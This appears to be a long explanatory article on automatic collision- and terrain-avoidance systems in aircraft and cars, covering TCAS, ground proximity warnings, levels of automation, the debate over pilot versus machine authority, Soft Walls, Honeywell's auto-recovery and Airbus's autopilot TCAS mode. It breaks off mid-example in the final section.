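# Automatic avoidance maneuvers in aircraft and cars that do not wait for the human to respond

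## Warnings, pilot responses and automatic maneuvers

An automatic avoidance maneuver is a change of path or speed that a machine makes to prevent a crash, without waiting for the pilot or driver. In 2016 a trainee F-16 pilot lost consciousness during combat practice and could not respond to warnings as his jet dived toward the ground. The jet's ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive and saved his life.

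Most safety equipment in cockpits and cars detects a danger and uses a light, a sound or a spoken command to warn the pilot or driver, who must then act to avoid it. Such warnings have prevented many crashes, but they fail when the person is unconscious, distracted, confused or too slow.

### From hazard to escape

An avoidance maneuver that begins with a warning takes seven steps. A sensor detects the hazard and the equipment raises an alert. The human then notices the alert, understands it, decides what to do and moves the controls. Finally, the vehicle takes time to respond. An airliner keeps sinking for a moment after its nose comes up, and a car keeps rolling after its brakes engage.

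Detection determines how much time is available, and nobody can predict how quickly the four human steps will use it up. The unconscious F-16 pilot could not take even the first step, and a busy pilot may miss an alert altogether. An AVweb article arguing for better traffic displays lists three things that can delay a pilot who does notice the alert: surprise, looking out of the window for confirmation and waiting for a controller to speak.

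An automatic maneuver removes all four. It doesn't change how the hazard is detected or how long the vehicle takes to respond. Without a human check, a wrong sensor reading can now move the aircraft before anyone can question it.

Automatic maneuvers can reduce unwanted interventions as well as late ones, at least where the sensors are good. A warning has to come early enough for a slow human to respond, so it must be based on a prediction further ahead, and the pilot or driver may well turn away unprompted in that time. An automatic system that reacts in a fraction of a second can wait until a crash is nearly certain.

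### Flying into the ground

In the late 1960s, a series of crashes killed hundreds of people when crews unintentionally flew working aircraft, still under control, into the ground or water. The industry calls this controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). In 1974, US regulators required large turbine-powered airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, invented by the engineer Donald Bateman.

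The original equipment measures the aircraft's height with a radar altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground directly below. A computer tracks changes in that height and sounds a warning when the aircraft sinks too fast, when the ground rises toward it too quickly, when it loses height after takeoff, or when it flies too low without its wheels and flaps set for landing. The most urgent message is a spoken "Pull up".

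Because the system measures straight down, it does not detect a steep mountainside ahead until the aircraft is almost over it, which may be too late. It also gives no warning when an aircraft is about to come down short of the runway, because once the crew has lowered the wheels and landing flaps, the computer treats the approaching ground as a normal landing. Enhanced versions, introduced in 1996, compare the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the world's terrain and can warn of a mountain ahead.

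Even with better detection, pilots must still notice a warning and respond to it. Ground proximity warnings tend to come when the crew is busy, and they nearly always surprise the pilots because the aircraft is not where they believe it to be. In 2015, the pilot of an Air France Boeing 777 near Mount Cameroon reacted immediately to the first warning and avoided the mountain. In 2008, a Polish Air Force transport with an enhanced ground proximity warning system crashed near Mirosławiec. Someone had disabled the warning sounds, and the captain lacked proper training on the system.

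### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

Another aircraft is harder to avoid than a mountain, because it moves and its pilot may dodge too. After a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and regulators began working on a device that would operate independently of air traffic control. Thirty years later, after a collision over Cerritos, California, the US Congress made such a device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), compulsory. International documents call the standard behind it ACAS.

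TCAS works through transponders, the radios that answer radar signals with data such as an aircraft's altitude. About once a second the equipment interrogates the transponders nearby, gets each aircraft's range from the time its reply takes, and works out how fast that range is shrinking. The main quantity is time, since a fast intruder is dangerous at a distance where a slow one is not. In its simplest form:

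time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed

The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, describes a correction for slow encounters, in which an aircraft could drift very close without the calculated time to collision ever getting short. Before dividing the range by the closing speed, the computer subtracts D²/range from the range. D is a safety distance that grows from 0.2 nautical miles at low level to 1.1 at high altitude. Above 20,000 feet, the threshold for a command is 35 seconds. Two jets closing head-on at 900 knots therefore reach it about nine nautical miles apart, and two closing at 180 knots reach it at a little over two. The aircraft must also meet an altitude test in the same cycle, which rules out those that will cross at safely different heights.

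TCAS produces two kinds of message. A traffic advisory (TA), announced as "Traffic, traffic", typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. It alerts the pilots so that they can look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they are not allowed to maneuver in response to it. A resolution advisory (RA) typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and is a command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Pilots have to follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

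Most TAs are not followed by an RA. Short- and medium-haul aircraft get roughly 215 TAs for each RA, according to airline data in the EUROCONTROL guide. An RA occurs about once in 3,000 flights on these aircraft, so a pilot can go years without a real one.

The computer picks a direction for the RA by projecting two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and comparing the vertical gap that each would leave at the closest approach. It normally selects the path with the larger gap, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the alternative leaves a gap of at least 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. It then selects the mildest command that achieves that gap. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data so that they do not send both aircraft the same way. The computer repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen,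 weaken or reverse the command as the encounter develops.

Both projected paths assume a pilot response. For a first RA, the calculation allows five seconds of reaction time, followed by a vertical acceleration of a quarter of a g. For a reversal or a stronger command, the pilot has two and a half seconds and should pull or push at a third of a g. The control movement is small. At 500 knots, going from level flight to the required climb means raising the nose about two degrees. That climb, at 1,500 feet per minute, gains 25 feet every second, so a pilot who starts five seconds later than the calculation allows loses about 125 feet of a margin that may be only 300 feet.

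Real pilots often fail to meet this standard. In radar recordings from busy European airspace in the late 2010s, EUROCONTROL found that pilots were correctly following only 55 percent of initial RAs eight seconds after the command.

EUROCONTROL calls pilot response the single most important factor in how well TCAS performs. A pilot who ignores a coordinated resolution advisory (RA) also restricts what the other aircraft's equipment can do.

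Some wrong responses come from misunderstanding the command and have little to do with how fast the pilot reacts. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 pilot who was told to "adjust vertical speed" during a climb and climbed much faster, although the command meant to climb more slowly. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet on TCAS, other pilots had occasionally made the same kind of error, and the next version of the software replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

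### Autopilots, flight directors and fly-by-wire

In a standard installation, TCAS is not connected to the autopilot, so the aircraft does not follow a command until the pilot acts. TCAS shows the resolution advisory (RA) on the displays and announces it over the loudspeaker, and the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the command by hand.

An autopilot is a computer that moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach and hold a target, such as an altitude, a heading or a rate of climb. A flight director does the same calculation but draws bars on the main display to show the pitch and bank to fly, and the pilot steers to match them. The pilot doesn't have to work out how much to pull, but still has to notice and pull. Airbus's AP/FD TCAS mode connects the RA to both systems, so that the autopilot can fly it or the pilot can follow the bars.

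In older aircraft, cables, rods and hydraulics link the pilot's controls to the surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which commands the surfaces. Software can therefore add to, limit or replace any control input the pilot makes. This makes full envelope protection possible, in which control logic keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, pitch, bank and angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if it grows too large. Fly-by-wire also suits fast, hard maneuvers, whereas designers normally restrict an ordinary autopilot to gentle ones so that a fault cannot cause violent movements. Cars need a simpler equivalent, a braking system that can build up pressure without the driver pressing the pedal.

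### Nuisance and false activations

Automatic systems sometimes produce nuisance activations, which are maneuvers that follow the system's rules but that the human did not need. Suppose one airliner is climbing quickly to level off at 30,000 feet while another is descending quickly to level off at 31,000. Both crews are following the controller's instructions and will pass 1,000 feet apart. TCAS has no data on the altitudes the crews have selected, so it assumes the climb and descent will continue, predicts a collision and issues RAs. If an autopilot flies them, the result is a nuisance activation. This pattern is common. In the European recordings, more than half of all "Level off" commands went to aircraft climbing or descending at over 2,000 feet per minute.

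A false activation instead results from wrong data or a wrongly perceived hazard. Occasionally, a fault lets an aircraft's transponder reply to the aircraft's own TCAS. The TCAS then tracks a phantom intruder at the aircraft's own position and altitude and issues an RA against it. A crew or autopilot that follows the RA may needlessly take the aircraft far from its assigned altitude.

Designers can reduce nuisance activations by tightening the thresholds, but the system may then act later in a real emergency. Reducing false activations requires better sensors, or a second source of data to check the first.

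A driver can often serve as that second source, because the driver can see that the road is empty when the car brakes for nothing. According to EUROCONTROL, however, airline pilots have no way of recognizing a false RA as it happens, and only later analysis of the data can reliably establish whether an RA was a nuisance. Pilots must therefore follow every RA unless a stall, wind shear or ground proximity warning takes priority. Under that rule, a pilot who flies the maneuver adds delay and error and has little opportunity to use judgment. This is the best argument for letting the autopilot fly an RA, but it does not necessarily apply to hazards that a human can see.

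Unnecessary alarms also make pilots trust a system less. According to the FAA, collision avoidance prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked properly in staged encounters, but the agency and the airlines judged them unsuitable because they would have produced so many unnecessary alarms in crowded airspace that crews would have stopped believing them. Even a well-designed system can cause near-collisions. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would cause some, but would reduce the total number by more than 90%.

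### Four ways to divide the work

Ground proximity warning systems and ordinary TCAS only warn the pilot, who must still carry out all four human steps. The equipment therefore cannot force an unneeded maneuver, but it also cannot help a pilot who has passed out.

Other systems warn the human first and act if the human does not respond. EUROCONTROL describes such equipment for remotely piloted aircraft. It alerts the remote pilot and proposes a maneuver, flies one itself if the pilot does not respond, and stops when the pilot tells it to. Automatic emergency braking in cars commonly follows the same order. Waiting for a response takes time, so the designer must either warn earlier or accept a more forceful maneuver.

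A system can also act as soon as the hazard crosses its threshold, while the human can still interrupt. Auto GCAS, the system that saved the F-16 pilot, works this way, as does the Airbus mode when the autopilot is on. If the pilot does nothing, the maneuver goes ahead. This protects an unconscious pilot, but an alert pilot who sees a mistake has to act quickly to stop it.

Finally, a system can act with no practical override. In normal operation, some envelope protections on fly-by-wire airliners keep the wing below its limiting angle of attack however far back the pilot pulls the stick. A pilot may still be able to shut down the computers behind these protections, but must know which switches to use and have time to reach them. A crew close to the ground may have neither the knowledge nor the time. This design guards against panic and confusion as well as unconsciousness, but it also gives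 the crew the least opportunity to recover when the sensors are wrong.

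## The argument over final authority, 1978 to 2012

The best-known theory of how to divide a job between a person and a computer came from work on undersea vehicles. In the 1970s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were studying craft with mechanical arms that an operator controls remotely. Signals arrive late and the water is often too murky for a camera, so a computer has to do short stretches of the work alone. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked the possible divisions of work in ten levels. The list below follows the shorter wording that later became standard.

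| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
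| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

Ground proximity warnings and resolution advisories (RAs) belong at level 4, because the equipment recommends one action and the pilot carries it out. For a pilot who has passed out, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because level 6 is the lowest level at which the machine acts when the human does nothing.

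A single scale of automation does not show which part of the job the computer has taken over, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the job into four parts: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each part to a different degree. An enhanced ground proximity warning system gathers and analyzes the data and chooses the action, "Pull up", but the pilot carries it out. Connecting the system to the autopilot changes only the last part, and most of the argument over final authority is about that connection.

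The three researchers wanted designers to consider first how automation affects the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They were wary of automating decisions where a mistake could kill, but accepted this in emergencies that leave a person no time to respond.

Scales of this kind entered official guidance, including the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard that lists levels from high to low. But Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. A simpler problem for avoidance maneuvers is that two systems can both be at level 6 even if one gives the pilot ten seconds to veto and the other gives one second, which is too short to be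 useful.

### The case for the pilot

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA, gave the pilot's side its best-known theory in guidelines published in the 1990s. His approach, which he called human-centered automation, starts from the premise that the pilot is responsible for a safe flight and must therefore be in command. The pilot has to be involved in order to command, and informed in order to be involved. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. Billings wanted the automation to monitor the pilot as well, which it can do without the power to overrule the pilot.

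An October 2001 letter in the Los Angeles Times, *Remote Pilot Concept May Not Fly*, explained that a pilot can override and disconnect an airliner's autopilot with a strong movement of the controls. The writer considered this essential because an autopilot computer, or one of the motors it drives, could suddenly go "insane" and destroy the aircraft.

The best argument for giving the pilot final authority is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. They write the rules years before the flight, while the pilot may know that there is smoke in the cabin or that the engine is about to quit. A pilot with final authority can break a rule when that is the only way to save the aircraft. Final authority also makes one identifiable person responsible for the result.

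All of this assumes that a person can act in time. Don Bateman, the inventor of the ground proximity warning system and by then a chief engineer at Honeywell, had seen as much as 30 seconds pass between a warning and any action by a pilot, according to AeroSafety World (2008). In two crashes that followed such warnings, the crews had full authority over their aircraft until impact. In 1989, a Boeing 747 freighter hit the ground near Kuala Lumpur about 18 seconds after its first warning. The crew had been busy setting radio frequencies, and only the flight engineer realized that something was wrong. In 2000, an Airbus A320 flew into the sea near Bahrain after about 11 seconds of "Pull up" warnings.

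These accidents don't prove that a machine should have taken over, since better displays might also have helped. The Bahrain captain pushed the nose down after seeing a warning that he was flying too fast for his flap setting. On the airspeed display, the red stripes that mark this limit come down from the top. Bateman thought the designers should have reversed the scale, so that a pilot steering away from the red would pull up. That change would make the pilot more reliable without taking away any authority, but it wouldn't help a crew that had stopped looking at the display.

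### Machine-initiated transfer of authority

Sheridan's group at MIT distinguished sharing control, where the human and the computer work on the same task at once, from trading control, where one hands the task to the other. In human-centered automation, the human decides when to trade. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, asked whether the computer should ever start a trade.

One of Inagaki's examples was an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot can stop on the runway up to a certain speed, but above it the aircraft has to fly. If the alarm sounds early in the takeoff run, the pilot has time to judge whether it is genuine and should decide whether to stop. Just below the limiting speed, a moment's hesitation can make either choice dangerous. Inagaki compared the risks mathematically and concluded that neither the human nor the computer should always hold authority, and that it should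 pass to the computer in the short period when a person is likely to decide too late.

He and two colleagues also added level 6.5 to the scale, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and does it immediately. Allowing time for a veto wastes time in an emergency, but acting without warning may startle the pilot into fighting the machine.

Inagaki and Sheridan returned to the question in 2012, using probability theory to compare designs that let the machine take over when a human fails to act or acts wrongly with designs that do not. They concluded that machine-initiated transfer of control can be justified even though the machine's own judgment is fallible. Sheridan's ten levels had described the possible arrangements, and he and Inagaki were now trying to establish when one of them is better.

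Someone who agrees with Billings can accept part of this. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe an autonomous system as one that receives "delegated and bounded authority" from a human. A pilot who switches on a recovery system before takeoff has delegated a narrow power in advance, for a moment when there will be no time to give permission. The argument is much weaker if the pilot cannot switch the system off, because then someone other than the pilot has delegated that power.

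### A test based on costs

Whether a machine should take over in a particular case depends on how trustworthy its alerts are and on what each kind of mistake costs. A short calculation combines the two. Suppose an alert has just sounded, and let:

- p be the chance that the alert is true
- L be the loss in a collision
- s be the chance that the machine avoids the collision
- r be the chance that the human avoids it
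- C be the cost of an unneeded maneuver
- b be the chance that the human also follows a false alert

If the machine acts, a true alert still ends in a collision with probability 1 − s, and every false alert costs a maneuver:

expected cost with the machine = p L (1 − s) + (1 − p) C

If the human decides, a false alert costs a maneuver only when the human follows it:

expected cost with the human = p L (1 − r) + (1 − p) C b

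The machine's cost is lower, and automatic action therefore better, when

p L (s − r) > (1 − p) C (1 − b)

The left side is the loss from collisions that the machine would prevent and the human would not, and the right side is the harm from unneeded maneuvers that the human would have refused to make.

In the first hypothetical case, an aircraft is seconds from hitting a hillside. Suppose p is 0.9, L is 1000, s is 0.98, r is 0.6, C is 10 and b is 0.5. The left side is 0.9 × 1000 × 0.38, or 342, and the right side is 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.5. The left side is larger, so the machine should act. With the other values unchanged, it should act even if only two alerts in a hundred were true.

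In a second invented case, the alert comes early, the pilot has plenty of time and the maneuver is more disruptive. Here p is 0.01, r is 0.95 and C is 100, with the other values unchanged. The left side falls to 0.3 and the right side rises to 49.5, so the human should decide. Automatic action would be better only if more than 62.5 percent of alerts were true.

RAs are a special case because b is close to 1 for a pilot who obeys the rule to follow them, so the right side is nearly zero. The machine then only has to fly the maneuver better than the pilot does.

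C can be large, however. If a faulty sensor makes the machine push the nose down near the ground, the unneeded maneuver can do as much harm as a collision. Setting C to 1000 in the first case raises the right side from 0.5 to 50. Letting the machine act is still the better choice, but with this C it would not be if fewer than about 57 percent of the machine's alerts were true.

### Why the last moment matters

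Waiting usually raises p, because it gives pilots time to turn away unprompted. According to Bateman, unwanted alerts from enhanced ground proximity warning systems fell from 3.1 per 1,000 flight legs in 1996 to 0.03 per 1,000 (30 per million) in 2003, for aircraft with up-to-date software and satellite navigation. Proponents of automatic recovery wanted fewer than one unwanted activation per million flights, so about 29 of every 30 unwanted alerts would have to end before the system acted.

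However, waiting lowers p if pilots respond to true alerts and ignore false ones, because the alerts still unanswered after a delay are then more often false. A pilot who does nothing may be unconscious, or may have looked out of the window and seen that the warning is wrong. A time delay therefore can't replace checks on the sensors and the map.

Waiting lowers r because it uses up the seconds a person needs to respond. Over the same period, s hardly changes. It begins to fall when the remaining time is too short to cover the escape maneuver, delays in the computer and controls, and a margin for position errors.

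An airliner sinking at 3,000 feet per minute toward flat ground can stop its descent within about 190 feet by pulling 0.2 g above normal gravity. It would otherwise cover that distance in just under four seconds. A pull of 0.5 g needs about 80 feet, or 1.6 seconds. The gentler pull must therefore start more than two seconds earlier, and earlier still if the ground is rising. A fighter that can pull 5 g can wait much longer.

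The best moment to act is therefore shortly before s begins to fall. By then r is low and, if the sensors are working properly, p is as high as it can safely get.

### Responsibility, skill and other people

Adding up expected harms does not determine who should be held responsible if an automatic maneuver ends badly. The captain is responsible for the flight, but an engineer, perhaps a decade earlier, chose the threshold at which the machine takes over.

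It also treats r as fixed. Crews who count on a rescue may watch less closely and practice less, so r may fall over the years. The machine would then look better in the calculation partly because it had made the pilots worse. This risk is smaller for a system that acts only in the last few seconds and that most crews never see working than for an autopilot they use every day.

Finally, L and C add up losses regardless of who suffers them. Avoiding one aircraft may endanger the people in another, and a maneuver that protects people on the ground may kill those on board. This last problem was mostly theoretical until September 11, 2001, when hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

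### Soft Walls

Sixteen days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush promised to look into technology that would let air traffic controllers take over a distressed aircraft and land it by remote control. Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001) reported that aviation experts widely rejected the idea because commands from the ground arrive late, hackers might break into the radio link, and the conspirators might be on the ground.

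Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed keeping the defense on board. His system, Soft Walls, would store a map of forbidden zones around city centers and other likely targets. It would find the aircraft's position from satellite signals and its own gyroscopes. As the aircraft approached a zone, the fly-by-wire computers would begin adding a push away from it to the pilot's commands. If the zone were on the left, the aircraft would start to drift right, and the pilot could correct by steering left. The push would grow as the aircraft got closer, until even full left control could not overcome it and the aircraft turned away.

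In the MIT group's terms, this is shared control. The pilot never hands over the aircraft completely and, as Lee explained in *Force field to repel hijacked planes*, could still make fine corrections to avoid another aircraft. The method is hard to place on the ten-level scale because the computer's share of control changes with distance from the forbidden zone. *Implementation of Automatic Airspace Avoidance in an Advanced Flight Control System* (Rokhsaz, Steck and Gunbatar, 2007) describes a similar method for a light single-engine aircraft. The controller took a larger share of control as a protected region around the aircraft overlapped the forbidden zone and as the aircraft's path toward the zone steepened. In simulations with and without crosswind, it kept the aircraft out of the zone while leaving the pilot some control.

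Lee allowed no override. A hijacker could reach any switch that a pilot could, and a code sent from the ground would bring back the vulnerable radio link and add a person who could be deceived or threatened.

Pilots objected strongly. One airline pilot told Salon that he could accept an aircraft that kept him from stalling but not one that took over navigation. The distinction is a good one, because no pilot has a reason to stall an airliner full of passengers, but a pilot with failing engines may have a good reason to enter a forbidden zone. Phaedra Hise, a private pilot and author, did not want to stake her life on electronics that might malfunction. Ed Badolato, a security consultant, compared the scheme to an invisible fence for a dog and doubted that it could work across 35,000 US flights a day.

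Lee argued that no emergency justifies landing on Fifth Avenue, and that it would be better to lose the aircraft and everyone aboard. This is consistent if the zone is Manhattan, because the loss on the ground could be many times larger than the loss in the air. The answer is much less clear for a quieter road. Salon raised the prospect that wealthy communities would lobby for their own zones and leave poorer ones with the risk of crash landings. Lee himself called the location of the zones partly a political, military and ethical question.

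He had no complete answer to some technical objections. To avoid a zone, the software might increase the thrust of an engine that was on fire. Someone on board with a suitable radio could jam the satellite signals, and the gyroscopes would then have to guide the aircraft without making it avoid a zone that wasn't there.

The cost test at first strongly favors Soft Walls against a hijacker. The hijacker wants the collision, so r is zero, and L includes everyone in the target. But nearly every aircraft that strays toward a zone has an innocent crew, so p is tiny, and C becomes very large if that crew is trying to land with a failing engine. The case for Soft Walls is therefore good for a few small zones around targets where an attack would kill thousands, but it weakens with each zone officials add.

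Boeing's research division, Phantom Works, worked with the university and asked the US Department of Defense for money to test the method in simulators and aircraft. According to Flight International, the division argued that crews should prefer Soft Walls to being shot at or having someone on the ground commandeer the aircraft. Lee expected pilots to be the hardest group to convince, which he blamed on a 2,000-year-old tradition of giving a ship's captain tremendous authority.

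### Honeywell's automatic terrain recovery

Before the attacks, Honeywell had begun work on a system to prevent ordinary accidents. It would connect the enhanced ground proximity warning system to the aircraft's flight controls, act if the crew did not, and return control to them as soon as the aircraft was on a safe path. Jensen (2003) reported on it in *Editor's Note* under the name Auto-Avoid. Honeywell later called it assisted recovery or automatic recovery.

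The company flew an early version in a small Beech King Air. The autopilot waited five seconds after a warning, then turned or climbed away. Warwick, a journalist, reported that a maneuver of less than 0.2 g was enough, comparable to a 30-degree banked turn. Choosing the path was harder because the database also held obstacles and forbidden airspace, and an aircraft unable to climb over one might have to fly between others. The patent *Aircraft autorecovery systems and methods* (Bateman, Gover and Johnson, 2006) describes a design that compares at least two escape routes and does nothing if its own components fail a validity check.

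Honeywell next tried the idea on an airliner, a United Airlines A319, near Monterey, California, according to Trimble's *Honeywell talking to Airbus and Boeing about fitting device*. On three flights, a test pilot steered toward a mountain with instructions not to respond to the warnings. Bateman said that the pilot found it hard to ignore the first "Pull up", but the aircraft recovered by itself each time. The flights showed that an airliner's flight controls could perform the maneuver, but three planned approaches to one mountain could not establish how often the system would act when it shouldn't.

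Computer re-creations of real accidents gave more evidence about timing. For the Bahrain crash, AeroSafety World reported, the simulated system let the warnings sound for six seconds and began a standard autopilot escape about four seconds before impact, after which the aircraft lost hardly any more height. For another A320, which flew into the Black Sea near Sochi in 2006, the system waited until five seconds before impact, and the aircraft also recovered. Because the engineers knew that both flights had crashed, p was 1 in each case, and the re-creations were evidence only about s.

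The crashes at Bahrain and Sochi showed that it was not enough for a system to act only when the pilot did nothing, because both captains had pushed their aircraft toward the water. By 2008, proponents wanted the system to act after an incorrect response as well as after none. That requires more authority, because the machine has to determine that the pilot's action is wrong and counteract it.

Aircraft manufacturers and pilots disliked the version that pilots could not override. Honeywell planned to certify a system with an override first, and later a "hardened" one without it that could also stop a hijacker or a suicidal pilot. A Boeing official told Jensen that pilots would be able to turn off any such system, because "pilots fly airplanes, not computers". An Airbus spokesman also insisted that pilots remain in control at all times, although Evans (1999) explained in *Safety in Avionics*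 that Airbus software already set hard limits that Boeing's did not. The Air Line Pilots Association liked the warnings, but compared an aircraft with no off switch to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*.

Bateman replied that computers had stabilized aircraft for years and that pilots would hardly want to turn those off. He said a crew that flew safely would never notice the new system. His answer was fair for routine flights, but the pilots were worried about what would happen when the system was wrong.

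The override mattered much less for accidents than for attacks. A distracted or confused crew is unlikely to switch off a system in the last few seconds, so a switch barely reduces s, and it protects everyone if the map is wrong. A hijacker would use the same switch at once. By combining accident prevention with security, Honeywell exposed a useful safety device to objections that applied mainly to the security version.

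Certification was another obstacle. A system that only warns can use software approved to a moderate standard, since pilots can ignore a bad warning. Software that takes control has to meet the strictest standard, and Jensen expected that to take years. Honeywell focused on selling the system for two new airliners, the Airbus A350 and the Boeing 787, because fitting it to existing aircraft would cost too much.

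In August 2008, AIN's *Avionics Update* reported that Honeywell was still testing the system. By then, Bateman had accepted that early versions needed a disable switch. As long as they had one, he said, some pilots would distrust the system, "and rightly so". He thought designers could remove the switch only after millions of flights without trouble. To reach that number, Honeywell first had to persuade airlines to install the version with the switch.

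## Airliner autopilots that fly collision avoidance commands, 2002 to 2026

While Honeywell was trying to connect terrain warnings to the flight controls, Airbus was connecting traffic warnings to them, and its system reached airline service. The Airbus work was a response to a collision on the night of July 1, 2002, between a Tupolev Tu-154 taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS, but they collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board.

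### The Überlingen collision

The two aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was also guiding a late arrival from a second screen, and technicians had switched off the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines for maintenance. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

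Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "Traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. At the same moment, the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down and the crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the command was to climb, but the instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS command. Both aircraft descended, and they collided at 34,890 feet.

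Simulations by EUROCONTROL confirmed that both TCAS units had worked as designed. The first pair of RAs would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. Engineers had also already developed a software modification that would have reversed the commands during the descent, and the aircraft would then have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversed command.

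The crews had learned different rules. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on FAA guidance, which clearly required pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory (RA). International rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

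The BFU therefore recommended changes including better training and clearer rules, such as one requiring pilots to follow an RA whatever the controller tells them. It didn't recommend automatic responses, although part of its reasoning supports them. It wrote that a pilot faced with an RA "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

Even the crew that obeyed its RA responded more slowly than the TCAS calculations allow for. The Boeing's captain disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after the RA, but he pushed the nose down with only about 0.1 g, and the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The standard response in those calculations reaches that rate about eight seconds after the RA.

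Airbus links this accident to its decision to develop an automatic response. Such a system might not have saved the Tupolev, because the autopilot's pitch control was off. The system could only have shown the crew which way to steer, and they were already disregarding a spoken command to climb. It would have been more likely to save the aircraft if the pilot had left the autopilot on for the descent, because the autopilot would then have started a climb unless someone stopped it.

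### Why pilots fly RAs badly

Under the older procedure, a pilot who receives an RA turns off the autopilot and the flight director, whose bars would otherwise keep pointing to the old path. The pilot then raises or lowers the nose until the needle on the vertical speed indicator moves from a red zone into a green one.

Pilots seldom fly this way. Paule Botargues, the Airbus engineer in charge of developing the new mode, explained in HindSight (2008), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, that an RA surprises and stresses pilots just when the procedure makes them abandon their usual flying technique for an unfamiliar one. Flight International added that they have to shift their attention to an indicator they rarely use and perform a very delicate maneuver with it, so they often overreact.

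Vertical speed also lags behind pitch, so a pilot who keeps pulling until the needle reaches the green zone has already pulled too far, and one who stops early may never get it there. Overreactions have injured people in the cabin and taken aircraft far from their assigned altitudes.

Underreactions are more common. *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine *Safety First*, reports a EUROCONTROL study from April 2021 in which crews responded correctly to 58.7 percent of RAs. In another 29.8 percent of cases they changed their path but did not reach the required vertical speed, and in the remaining 11.5 percent they did nothing, overreacted or went the wrong way. Crews followed "Climb" and "Descend" commands correctly only 33.7 percent of the time. These commands require the largest change of path, so a poor response to them loses the most separation.

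### How the AP/FD TCAS mode works

The mode is part of the autopilot's software and uses the commands that TCAS already produces. It arms when TCAS issues a traffic advisory (TA), without changing the aircraft's path. "TCAS" then appears in blue on the strip at the top of the main display that lists the autopilot's modes. The pilot flying announces "TCAS blue" and checks that the autothrust, which controls engine power, is engaged.

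If an RA follows, the mode engages by itself. The next step depends on the type of RA.

A corrective RA requires a change of vertical speed. The autopilot aims for a speed 200 feet per minute inside the green zone, so a command to climb at 1,500 feet per minute produces a target of 1,700. This margin is mainly for the pilots. Airbus doubled it from 100 feet per minute in its early design after trials showed that a needle at the very edge of the green zone could mislead them. For a "Level off" command, the target is zero.

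A preventive RA, such as "Monitor vertical speed", only forbids certain vertical speeds. If the aircraft is already outside the forbidden range, the autopilot holds the current vertical speed. It also completes any level-off under way, since a preventive RA never forbids level flight.

Whenever TCAS strengthens, weakens or reverses the command, the autopilot changes its target to match.

After the "Clear of conflict" announcement, the autopilot switches to an ordinary vertical speed mode and returns at 1,000 feet per minute toward the altitude selected before the encounter. It normally keeps steering along the planned route throughout the maneuver.

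If the autopilot is off when the RA sounds, the mode engages on the flight director instead. The flight director bars appear even if the pilots had switched them off, and the pilot flies by hand to center them.

With the autopilot on, the crew must check that the vertical speed reaches the green zone, tell the controller about the maneuver, and choose a suitable mode afterward. They can take over at any time. If the collision avoidance mode fails to engage, the pilot must turn off both the autopilot and the flight director and use the older procedure. This arrangement is close to Inagaki's level 6.5, at which the computer announces an action and performs it immediately.

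### An encounter at 35,000 feet

Suppose an Airbus is flying level at 35,000 feet when another aircraft approaches at almost the same altitude. A traffic advisory (TA) comes 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and arms the autopilot's TCAS mode. Thirteen seconds later, TCAS commands a climb.

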